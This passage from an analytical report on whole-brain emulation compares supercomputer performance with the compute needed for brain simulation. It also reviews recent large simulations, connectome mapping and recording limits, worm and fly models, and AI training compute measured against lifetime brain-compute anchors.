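LineShine is much faster on some problems than on others. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its Linpack speed as about 80 per cent of its theoretical peak of 2.736 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Linpack suits modern processors because they can do many calculations with each number they fetch from memory. In HPCG, another test for which TOP500 publishes results, processors spend most of their time fetching numbers. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026) gives LineShine's HPCG speed as 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is the best result in the world but only 0.8 per cent of the machine's peak.

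Brain simulation is more like HPCG than Linpack. When a model neuron fires, the program has to look up a thousand or more synapses whose target neurons are scattered across memory, and it may do only one or two sums for each. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with as many neurons as a human brain, run on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes (its separate computers). The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1.1 per cent of those nodes' combined peak. A chemistry program that won the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize for parallel computing reached 58.9 per cent of peak on LineShine, according to The Vanguard USA's *Chinese Team Wins 2026 ACM Gordon Bell Prize* (2026).

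The operations that remain in an event-driven simulation are irregular, and processors handle them badly, which offsets part of the saving. Someone who compares an event-driven estimate of the compute needed with a machine's peak speed could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

The problem has been getting worse for decades. Amir Gholami and colleagues, in *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), found that every two years the peak speed of computing hardware had grown 3 times, the speed of memory 1.6 times and the speed of the connections between chips 1.4 times. Over twenty years, at those rates, arithmetic becomes about 59,000 times faster, memory 110 times and connections 29 times. To stay busy, a processor now has to do more than 500 times as much arithmetic with each number it fetches as it did twenty years ago. AI programs can often do this because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers,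 but brain simulations usually can't.

The amount of memory also matters. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a spiking network needs 8,000 terabytes and the ion-channel model 10,000. JUPITER has 23,536 processing units, each with 96 gigabytes of fast memory and 120 of slower memory, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). That comes to about 5,100 terabytes, which is too little to hold the spiking network, although JUPITER is fast enough to run it. LineShine has about 13,000 terabytes, enough to hold the ion-channel model, but it would run the model thousands of times slower than real time. The model with metabolism needs a million terabytes, about 77 times as much as LineShine has.

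Spikes also have to travel between chips. Two of JUPITER's graphics chips in the same node can exchange 150 gigabytes a second in each direction, but each chip's link to the rest of the machine carries only 25. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, nearly 300,000 processes (separately running copies of the program) each had to send spikes to about 19,000 others on average. The average message was 357 bytes, but network links work efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes. Sent separately, such messages would use only about 4.4 per cent of a link's capacity.

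Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by bundling messages that were heading the same way. They also used the time a spike takes to travel along an axon, which averages about 76 time steps in their model. The program can send the spike early, while the processors are busy with something else, and deliver it at the right step. Together, these changes made the whole simulation 59 to 262 per cent faster than standard communication methods did.

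### Early runs and the Human Brain Project

Eugene Izhikevich, whose neuron model is described earlier in this report, simulated a network the size of a human brain in 2005. It had 10^11 neurons and almost 10^15 synapses, and ran on a cluster of 27 processors. Simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days, about 4.3 million times slower than real time.

Izhikevich couldn't store the synapses, since even one byte for each would have taken about 1,000 terabytes. The program recomputed each neuron's connections from a fixed rule whenever it needed them. The network couldn't learn, because no changes to the synapses were saved. Izhikevich said that one simulated second made no significant contribution to neuroscience, and that he had done it to find out what such a simulation would require.

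The Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram started in Lausanne in the same year, put detail before size. Its best-known result, from 2015, was a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with 31,000 neurons and some 37 million synapses. Izhikevich's network had about three million times as many neurons, but Blue Brain's neurons had realistic branching shapes and many kinds of ion channel. The team placed synapses where model axons and dendrites came close together. The 2015 model left out glial cells and lasting changes in synapses.

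In 2009, Markram said that a detailed model of a human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union began funding the Human Brain Project, which he had proposed, in 2013. It ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* groups it with earlier attempts that "fell largely flat". That is fair if the project is judged by Markram's forecast, but it helped produce tools that others still use. One is NEST, a widely used program for simulating spiking networks. In EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite*, the neuroscientist Markus Diesmann says NEST "would not be where it is today" without its supporters, among whom he names the project. Researchers have used NEST to simulate test networks of up to 10^9 neurons and 10^13 synapses.

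The table lists the larger runs since then. The number of simulated neurons varies by a factor of about 20,000, but the runs with the most neurons don't simulate them in the most detail.

| Run | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 14,012 graphics chips | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Simple |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 9 million | 26 billion | Detailed |
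| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 32 graphics chips | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Simple |
| Random test network, 2025 | Leonardo, 1,024 graphics chips | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | Simple |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Simple |

### A detailed mouse cortex

In November 2025, a team from Japan and the United States published a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* reports that the model has 86 interconnected regions and that the team wants to use it for virtual experiments on Alzheimer's disease and epilepsy. The cortex holds only about an eighth of a mouse's neurons, so this was not a whole-brain simulation.

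The run sustained an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, less than 2 per cent of Fugaku's Linpack speed. CerebroSim's rate on LineShine was about three times as high, but its network had nearly 10,000 times as many neurons. Fugaku therefore did about 3,000 times as much arithmetic per neuron in each second of running time. This ratio is only a rough guide to how much more computation a detailed simulation needs, because the two simulations may have taken different amounts of running time to simulate a second of brain activity.

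Simulating a human brain in the same detail and at the same pace would take nearly 10,000 Fugakus or, going by Linpack speeds, about 1,900 LineShines. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for the ion-channel model is fairly close, at 10^22 FLOP/s, or about 4,500 times LineShine's speed. Today's supercomputers can simulate a piece of mouse brain in detail, but a human brain at that level is still far too large for them.

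### The Digital Brain and the JUPITER estimate

The Digital Brain, which Wenlian Lu and colleagues described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2024), ran on graphics chips. Published accounts of its scale differ. Feng and colleagues give it 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, and 47.8 trillion synapses. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025), give it up to 10 billion neurons and say it didn't store individual synapses. Even the larger figures give only about 560 synapses per neuron, less than half the lowest usual estimate for a human brain.

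Golosio and colleagues set out to store every synapse. They wrote a version of NEST in which each graphics chip builds its own share of the network in its own memory, without exchanging data with the other chips. They tested it on two models. One represents 32 vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex, with a patch of one square millimetre for each area. This model ran about 15 times slower than real time, and the new method cut the time to build its network from 686 seconds to about 56.

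The other model is a random network with no brain areas, in which any neuron can connect to any other. Researchers use it to test how well software runs on larger machines. The biggest run used 1,024 of the chips in Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer whose operator limits larger jobs. To estimate the needs of bigger networks, Golosio and colleagues had four processes build their shares of the network as if thousands of other processes were building the rest. This measures memory use and building time but doesn't simulate any neurons firing.

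They concluded that JUPITER could hold a network of 2 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses, about as many as in the human cortex. The synapse count is plausible, since each Leonardo chip held 2.5 billion synapses in 64 gigabytes of memory. At the same density, JUPITER's 96-gigabyte chips could hold 3.8 billion each, or about 9 × 10^13 in total. But the estimate covers only whether the network would fit in memory, not how fast it would run.

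Some press reports presented the estimate as an achievement. Tangermann wrote that the team had "demonstrated" that such a network could run on JUPITER, although none of the paper's simulations used that machine. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* (June 2026) describes four leading projects on the supercomputer, including one about the brain. That project trained an AI model on images of tissue from 21 post-mortem brains, which is useful for mapping but doesn't simulate neurons firing.

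### CerebroSim

A network with 86 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses ran on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen in 2026. It has about 1,160 synapses per neuron, close to the bottom of the range for a human brain. The run is described in *CerebroSim*, a preprint whose corresponding author, Yutong Lu, is LineShine's chief designer, so an independent check would be useful.

Feng and colleagues used brain scans to lay out the network. They divided the brain into blocks and gave each block neurons in proportion to its volume of grey matter. A second kind of scan, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, supplied the probability that neurons in one block connect to neurons in another. The resolution is much finer in the cortex, which has 18,432 blocks for 16 billion neurons, than in the rest of the brain, which has 1,536 blocks for 70 billion neurons, most of them in the cerebellum.

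Within these limits, the program connects neurons at random, because the scans show roughly which blocks are connected but not which neuron connects to which. It also draws the strengths and delays of the connections from bell curves. The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire models, and random background signals help keep them active.

The synapses never change because Feng and colleagues left out plasticity, saying there isn't enough biological evidence to set its rules across a whole brain. Fixed synapses also save memory because the team, like Izhikevich, can regenerate a synapse from a rule instead of storing it. In a test on 144 nodes, regeneration and a more compact index reduced memory use to 21.8 per cent of the original, although it isn't clear from the paper whether the full run used regeneration.

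A network that learned would lose that saving, but LineShine could probably manage without it. At eight bytes each, 10^14 synapses take 800 terabytes, a small part of the machine's memory. Updating them would take extra time, and some learning rules require storing several more numbers per synapse. The main obstacle to adding learning seems to be that nobody knows the right rules, as Feng and colleagues say.

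The whole-brain network needed at least 4,608 nodes, and using four times as many made the simulation nearly four times faster. The main calculation took a little under 50 minutes. Feng and colleagues don't state how many seconds of brain activity this covered, so readers can't work out how far the simulation was from real time. That makes it hard to compare with the estimates for real-time simulation in the table at the start of this section.

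The published results are modest. Feng and colleagues show the firing of 5,638 neurons from a part of the cortex that handles touch. The neurons fire fairly evenly in a normal version of the model and in a more irregular, clustered way in an epileptic version. Few neuroscientists would be surprised that a network can do this. The team also acknowledges an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and the signals brain scanners record.

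### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic computers try to avoid the memory problem by keeping each group of neurons next to the memory that holds its synapses. Each part of the chip works only when a spike reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues think that mammal-scale emulation will require new computer designs that overcome the limits on memory and connections, and neuromorphic machines are one attempt at this.

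The cortical microcircuit, a 2014 model of every neuron and synapse under a square millimetre of cortex, became a common test for brain simulations. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Tetzlaff and colleagues, 2025) describes how groups competed to run it faster. Within a few years they ran it in real time, then faster than real time, while using much less energy. The test is demanding because designers can't make it easier by giving neurons fewer connections than they have in the brain.

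Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, is among the largest neuromorphic machines. It has 1,152 chips, up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and it draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel said the machine could run all its neurons 20 times faster than a human brain. About 75 Hala Points would match a human brain's neuron count and draw less than 200 kilowatts.

This result changes when synapses are counted, because Hala Point has only about 110 for each neuron, less than a tenth of the human figure. Holding 10^14 synapses would take about 780 machines, which together would draw about two megawatts. That is around a twentieth of LineShine's power but as much as 100,000 brains use. This estimate assumes that 780 machines could exchange spikes without slowing each other down, which nobody has tried. The neuron models the chips support are also fairly simple, so the chips would be of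 little help if a copy needs to model ion channels or chemistry.

### What a brain-sized network shows

Simulation size matters to neuroscientists because each neuron in a scaled-down network must have fewer inputs than in the brain, or stronger ones, and either change alters the network's activity. Diesmann, who leads the Jülich work on large simulations and is one of Golosio's co-authors, told New Scientist that large networks can do "qualitatively different things" from small ones. If he is right, some features of the brain's activity will appear only at full size, and researchers need big machines to find them.

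*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of simplified brain models, argues that researchers will still need such models even as spiking simulations grow more powerful. A researcher who wants to know how a drug changes activity across the brain may have to run a model thousands of times with different settings, which isn't practical if every run occupies a supercomputer.

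*CerebroSim* is good evidence against one form of the claim that present computers can't copy a brain. If simple neurons and fixed synapses were enough, an existing machine could hold and run a network of the right size. It might run slowly, but it would still be a copy. Anyone who claims the hardware is inadequate must now argue that a copy needs much more detail than this, or that it has to run in real time.

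The run is much weaker evidence that anyone is close to emulating a brain. Thomas Nowotny, a professor at the University of Sussex, told New Scientist that even if researchers can make brain-sized simulations, "we can't make simulations of the brain". CerebroSim sets its connections and their strengths at random within broad limits, so it contains nobody's memories and no skills.

Before training, an AI model's connections have random strengths and it produces gibberish, even though running it takes as much memory and as many operations as running the trained model. The gibberish is not evidence that the computer is too small. Similarly, CerebroSim's lack of intelligent behaviour is weak evidence about whether a correctly wired network of the same size would be intelligent.

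## What brain mapping and recording have achieved

To wire a network correctly, researchers need two kinds of data from a real brain. Wiring data show which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. Activity data show when neurons fire, and how the others respond when one fires. Neuroscientists have complete maps of the neurons and synapses, called connectomes, for a few very small animals, but don't yet have a complete recording of activity for any.

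### From a living brain to a working model

Researchers have to record a brain's activity before they map its wiring, because the mapping destroys the brain. In the process Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers record from the living animal, then kill it and fix its brain with chemicals that preserve its structure.

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between the two sides of a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Following them requires images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across. An ordinary light microscope can't separate points closer together than about 250 nanometres, so most groups use electron microscopes and cut the brain into slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick. The main alternative is expansion microscopy, in which researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls everything inside it apart evenly. After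 a 16-fold expansion, two points that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, which is far enough for a light microscope to separate them.

Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron through them. If the images are 20 nanometres apart, a one-millimetre axon passes through 50,000 of them, and a program that loses the axon once every 10,000 images will break the trace about five times. Human proofreaders look for these breaks and for places where the program has merged two neurons into one.

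A finished brain map still lacks many of the numbers a model needs, because electron microscopes reveal little about a synapse's molecules. Modellers usually assume that two neurons with more synapses between them have a stronger connection, and use software to predict whether that connection excites or inhibits. They adjust the remaining settings until the model reproduces recorded brain activity. They then check the model against recordings they held back or experiments in which someone switched neurons on or off, or they connect it to a simulated body and see how it behaves.

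### The maps so far

The table shows how far mapping at the level of single synapses had got by September 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, with about ten datasets from different worms | Complete |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain, 166,000 with the nerve cord | One female brain; one male brain with its nerve cord | Complete |
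| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain, imaged several times | Under way |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | About 1,700 axons |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, with 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses | 104 neurons in the first release |

The first worm map took 15 years. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues in Cambridge traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed images and published the result in 1986. They combined slices from several worms, assuming that all worms have nearly the same wiring. Later maps show that 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Nobody knows how much these differences matter for a model.

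Proofreading the female fly's brain took about 33 person-years, or under half an hour per neuron. The earliest dense tracing of fly neurons took about 11 hours per neuron.

The mouse sample is valuable because the MICrONS consortium, which mapped it, also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex before the mouse died. Datasets that combine wiring and activity from one animal are very rare. But the sample is only 0.2 per cent of the brain, and axons often run much further than a millimetre, which means that many inputs to its neurons came from cells outside the sample.

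Zanichelli and colleagues give two figures for the human sample's share of the brain, 0.00007 per cent in their text and 0.000001 per cent in a table. The sample measures about 1.05 cubic millimetres, and a human brain measures 1 to 1.4 million:

1.05 ÷ (1.0 to 1.4 million) = 0.000075 to 0.0001 per cent

The figure in the text is therefore about right, and the one in the table is roughly a hundred times too small, probably because somebody wrote one millionth as 0.000001 and then added a per cent sign. Mapping the whole brain means repeating the work about a million times.

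### What a whole mammalian brain would take

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome and about $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish projects, in 2025 dollars. At $100 per neuron, mapping a whole brain would cost $10 million for a larval zebrafish, $7 billion for a mouse and $8.6 trillion for a human. Mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated than a young fish's, and proofreading just the local part of one mouse cortical neuron's axon takes about 40 hours, or $400 if proofreaders earn $10 an hour.

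Imaging is cheaper than proofreading, though it takes a lot of equipment. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and record up to 200 million voxels a second, allowing for downtime. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10^17 voxels that are 10 nanometres across, so twenty of these microscopes would need

5 × 10^17 ÷ (20 × 2 × 10^8) ≈ 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years

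A human brain has about 1.2 × 10^21 such voxels, which the same twenty microscopes would take 9,500 years to image. Finishing in ten years would take about 19,000 microscopes. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, they would cost roughly $10 billion to $190 billion.

Even the mouse calculation looks optimistic next to a real project. One American group plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years with two 91-beam microscopes, although it will spend part of that time developing its methods. At that pace, a whole mouse brain in five years would need about 90 microscopes. (Zanichelli and colleagues say 40 to 50, but they seem to have counted the 10-millimetre blocks and forgotten that each takes two microscopes.)

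A few very large data centres could hold images of a whole human brain if the images were compressed. Uncompressed, at two bytes per voxel, they would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes). One estimate of the world's total storage capacity in 2025 was 16 zettabytes. Researchers have compressed such images 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace, which would reduce the total for a human brain to 16 to 22 exabytes.

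In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published an estimate of the cost of mapping a whole mouse connectome. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives the figures as $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, or $100 to $300 per neuron, and says the work would take up to 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same report for a proofreading cost "upwards of $1 billion". The total is therefore uncertain, but proofreading is clearly the largest part of it.

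The Asimov Press essay, by one of Zanichelli's co-authors, argues that three recent advances make it possible to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron. The advances are better expansion microscopy, protein barcodes that help software tell neurons apart, and PATHFINDER, a Google program that does much of the proofreading.

PATHFINDER could plausibly cut the cost that much. According to Asimov Press, it can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of a human proofreader's time, a mouse brain of 450 cubic millimetres would take 6.7 million hours, or $67 million at $10 an hour. That speed comes from a preprint's tests on high-quality images, so it may not hold for a whole brain.

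The microscopes also look affordable. In 2025, a group using expansion and a standard light microscope imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. At that rate, about 67 such microscopes could image a mouse brain in five years, not counting the time for repeated staining.

Barcodes are the most doubtful part of the plan. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own combination of 18 proteins. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2^18, or about 262,000, combinations. Around 270 of a mouse's 70 million neurons would share each combination, though software could usually separate them by position. Getting the barcodes into the neurons is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a virus that reaches 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells when injected into the blood, but a complete map needs nearly all of them. E11's test covered about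 0.01 cubic millimetres, a 45,000th of a mouse brain. Only living cells make the proteins, so barcoding a human brain would mean infecting a person with the viruses before death.

A mouse connectome for $100 million is possible but unproven. At the same cost per neuron, a human connectome would cost about $120 billion.

### The limits on recording

Microscopes can take years to image a preserved brain, but researchers have to record activity quickly, in a live and often moving animal. The most widely used method for recording large numbers of neurons is calcium imaging. Researchers alter the neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium rises inside the cell, as it does after a spike. The glow changes slowly, so it usually blurs individual spikes together. Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond directly to the membrane's voltage. It is fast enough to detect spikes, but the signal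 is faint and the bright light it needs can damage cells. Electrodes detect spikes very well, but only from nearby neurons.

| Animal and method | Neurons recorded at once | Share of the brain's neurons | Measurements per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, calcium | 150 | 50% of the nervous system | 1.7 |
| Larval zebrafish, calcium | Over 70,000 | 70 to 80% | 1 |
| Larval zebrafish, voltage | 25,000 to 33,000 | 25 to 33% | Over 200 |
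| Mouse, calcium | Up to 1 million | 1.4% | 2 |
| Mouse, voltage | 300 | 0.0004% | 400 |
| Human, electrodes | About 100 | 0.0000001% | Enough to catch each spike |

Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while resolving single spikes. The website of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for a whole-brain recording at 95 per cent. Zebrafish larvae come closest because they are transparent, but the voltage recording in the table came from a single fish with its head held still. The fly's brain is smaller, but it is full of air tubes that scatter light, and fast recordings of the whole fly brain can't separate individual cells.

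Recording capacity, measured as the number of neurons multiplied by the number of measurements per second, has improved about a hundredfold since 2008. Measuring all of a mouse's neurons 200 times a second would require another 7,000-fold improvement over the best calcium recording. These methods may never achieve that, because brain tissue scatters light and microscopes can see single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. In humans, surgeons can insert fine probes during operations that are already necessary, which typically allows 10 to 20 minutes of recording. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that anyone emulating a mouse or a human will have to predict what most neurons do from their structure and molecules.

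An experiment on worms suggests that making that prediction will be difficult. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to switch on single neurons (optogenetics) and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. The worm has over 300 of these signalling molecules, called neuropeptides, but researchers have sensors for only about a dozen neuromodulators and neuropeptides in any animal.

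The same kind of experiment would be enormous in a fly, which has about 20 billion possible pairs of neurons. Dean Pospisil and colleagues have proposed testing only the pairs that share a synapse, which make up about 0.01 per cent of the total, or around two million. This would work only if neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, and Randi's experiment suggests that this is often false in worms. It may be closer to true in flies, but nobody has done the experiment in flies.

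### From wiring to behaviour in worms

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm *C. elegans*, from its ion channels to its movements. Researchers had already known the worm's wiring for 25 years, and a worm model runs easily on an ordinary computer. The simulated worm can crawl, but unlike real worms, it can't yet find food, seek a comfortable temperature or learn.

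Electrical recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project's modellers had to fill in the rest from related channels in other species. Recordings of large numbers of neurons in moving worms were also very rare, because the worm's body bends so much that each cell was hard to track. The simulation sent signals from the neurons to the body but none back, so the model worm couldn't respond to its own movements or surroundings.

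BAAIWorm, a Chinese project published in 2024, closed that loop. It models 136 of the worm's neurons, fewer than half, in great detail, and its simulated body zigzags towards food much as a real worm does. But the modellers adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings, without requiring them to match the neurotransmitters each neuron uses. Many different sets of strengths could produce similar activity, so the model may reproduce the worm's behaviour without working the way its brain does.

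Another approach is to train a neural network to predict the worm's activity from its earlier activity, without modelling the biology. Quilee Simeon and colleagues did this with recordings from 284 worms, and their models gave useful predictions for up to about 20 seconds. Extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from more than 8,000 worms, judging by how quickly the error fell as they added data.

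### The fly model and the fly in a body

The best evidence that wiring alone can explain a lot comes from the fruit fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fly's brain with over 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, connected as they are in the female connectome. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire model. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses multiplied by one constant for the whole brain, the only number the team fitted. They set it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a neuron that extends the mouthparts fires at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

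Shiu and colleagues then tested the model's predictions against experiments on real flies. They stimulated the model's taste neurons and compared the other neurons that became active with calcium recordings. They also silenced neurons in the model to see which ones feeding depended on, and compared the results with flies whose neurons they had silenced genetically. In other tests, they used light to switch on neurons that the model predicted would trigger a behaviour. Of 164 predictions, 91 per cent were correct, and the model correctly predicted that one little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

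This is impressive for a model with one fitted number, but most of the tests involved feeding and grooming, two fairly simple and well-studied behaviours. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, unlike a real fly's. The model also has no neuromodulation beyond excitation and inhibition, and no gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. It is hard to say whether it would do as well on courtship or navigation, which depend more on the fly's internal state and memory.

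A smaller model of the fly's visual system supports the idea that real wiring matters. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues fixed its connections to match the map and trained the remaining settings to detect motion in film clips. After training, the model's neurons responded to particular directions of movement, as the same types of neuron do in real flies. When the team altered the wiring or swapped excitation and inhibition, the model performed much worse.

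In March 2026, the brain emulation company Eon Systems presented a model fly brain controlling a simulated body. Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that Shiu owns shares in the company. The model can't learn, so unlike real flies, it can't remember a smell or avoid a place where something bad happened.

It is also hard to tell how much of such a fly's behaviour comes from its brain model. Another group had already taught a simulated fly body to walk and fly using an ordinary artificial neural network, which learned by trial and error and by copying real flies. The body's movements were lifelike although the network contained no fly wiring. A video of lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence of emulation. A more informative test would be to scramble the brain model's wiring, leave the body's controls unchanged, and see how much of the behaviour remains.

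### A benchmark for zebrafish

ZAPBench, a public dataset from 2025, tests whether a model can predict a brain's activity. It contains two hours of recordings from more than 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish. The fish's head was fixed, but the fish could try to swim in response to moving patterns, flashes of light and other images in nine tasks. The model must use a stretch of recorded activity to predict what comes next. One task is left out of training to test whether the model can also predict activity in a task it wasn't trained on.

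The best early models predict the next second or so fairly well but do worse further ahead. Adding data from two other fish to the training of one model did not improve its predictions. These models don't include the fish's wiring or body, so they show what is possible from past activity alone. The group behind ZAPBench is also mapping the same fish's connectome, which Zanichelli and colleagues expected to be finished within about a year of their report. Modellers will then be able to measure how much knowing the wiring improves the predictions.

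Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues built a simple model of part of the brainstem from the wiring of about 3,000 neurons in one fish that help control eye movements. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish.

### Models fitted to brain scans

Since nobody can record most of a human brain's neurons, some researchers model the signals that scanners can detect from outside the head. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a plan to do this on a large scale. In the first of ten rounds of experiments, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. A powerful MRI scanner locates their brain activity to within about a millimetre, and magnetic sensors on the head time it to within about a millisecond. The team will train neural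 networks to predict these signals and the volunteers' behaviour.

The result could be very useful to doctors, but it won't be an emulation. In the human sample described above, a cubic millimetre of cortex contained 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses. The MRI scanner reduces all of that to one number that changes over time, and a vast number of circuits could produce the same number. Like the language model trained on a diary, a network fitted to scans can match the outputs without having the same internal causes.

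The Stanford team's "super-resolution" hypothesis is that a model made to match the MRI, the magnetic signals and the behaviour all at once will also get details right that are finer than its scanners can resolve, with accuracy rivalling that of electrodes inside the brain. Combining the measurements will certainly rule out some circuits that each one alone would allow. But it would be surprising if this recovered the wiring of individual neurons, since even recordings of single cells are often not enough to do that in worms.

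### Whether data or hardware is the main barrier

The worm is the strongest evidence for Zanichelli and colleagues' view that a shortage of data holds emulation back more than hardware does. Its nervous system has 300 neurons, and its wiring has been public since 1986. Nobody has built a model that reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour, and computing power can't be the reason, because any modern laptop can run a model of its nervous system.

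The worm might be a misleading example, because it relies unusually heavily on chemical signals that drift between cells, and few of its neurons fire spikes. Shiu's results suggest that wiring explains more in a fly. But emulating a larger brain would take far more data of every kind, and even a perfect connectome shows the wiring at only one moment. Neuroscientists can't yet reliably track how synapses grow, strengthen and disappear across a brain.

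If this is right, researchers have failed to simulate even a worm because they don't have the measurements they need. The lack of a working brain copy is then only weak evidence about whether computers are powerful enough for general AI.

Zanichelli and colleagues have an interest in this conclusion, since most of them work in the field that would receive the funding for more data. The Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in Seattle, likewise says that even with far more computing power, scientists would still have to infer what some neurons do, but one of its investigators co-wrote the 2025 report. The argument from the worm is hard to rebut, though, and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

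Hardware could still become the main barrier if better data from small animals show that an emulation needs the chemistry inside every synapse. Fitting a model also takes much more computing than running it once. The Digital Brain simulation ran at about a 120th of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. Repeating that run a thousand times while adjusting the settings would take about 14 months on the whole machine. The team instead tuned a smaller network first and transferred the settings to the large one. That shortcut works only if the same settings suit both networks, which is harder to assume for a detailed copy of one person's brain.

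## Training compute of AI systems against biological anchors

A computer as fast as a brain still needs the right program to be intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that Moravec predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. The fastest supercomputers had passed 10^15 FLOP/s by 2010, but nobody had a program that would make one of them intelligent.

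AI developers now get such programs mostly by training. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a photograph. Training it took about 10^19 FLOP, enough to classify a billion photographs. He describes training as a way of turning compute and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. A forecast of general AI based on hardware must therefore include the total compute needed to train the system as well as the speed needed to run it.

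### One human lifetime

The simplest total to take from biology is the computation a brain does while its owner grows up. Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, worked it out in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). She assumed that an intelligent person takes about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, to become fully productive. With a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s, the total is:

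10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

The cluster of 100,000 H100 chips described earlier could do that in under three hours at its peak speed.

AI developers passed this total years ago. Google used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train PaLM, a language model from 2022. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 lifetimes, to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Developers seldom publish such figures, and some have probably trained larger models since. The largest known AI data centre would perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 3,000 lifetimes, if it ran for 90 days at 40 per cent of a 10^21 FLOP/s peak.

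The comparison depends on how much compute it takes to match the brain.

| FLOP/s to match the brain | FLOP in a lifetime | Grok 4's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 times as much |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 times as much |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 times as much |
| 10^18 | 10^27 | Half as much |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 2,000 times too little |
| 10^22 | 10^31 | 20,000 times too little |

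At 10^18 FLOP/s, Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a network of spiking neurons, Grok 4's training compute equals half a lifetime of brain activity, and a 90-day run using all of the largest data centre would equal about three lifetimes. If matching a brain requires modelling every ion channel, no AI system has been trained with anything close to the compute for a human upbringing. But Carlsmith's range for matching the brain's performance, based on counting signals, ends at 10^17 FLOP/s, and Grok 4's training used more than a lifetime's worth of compute at any value in that range.

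### Cotra's six anchors

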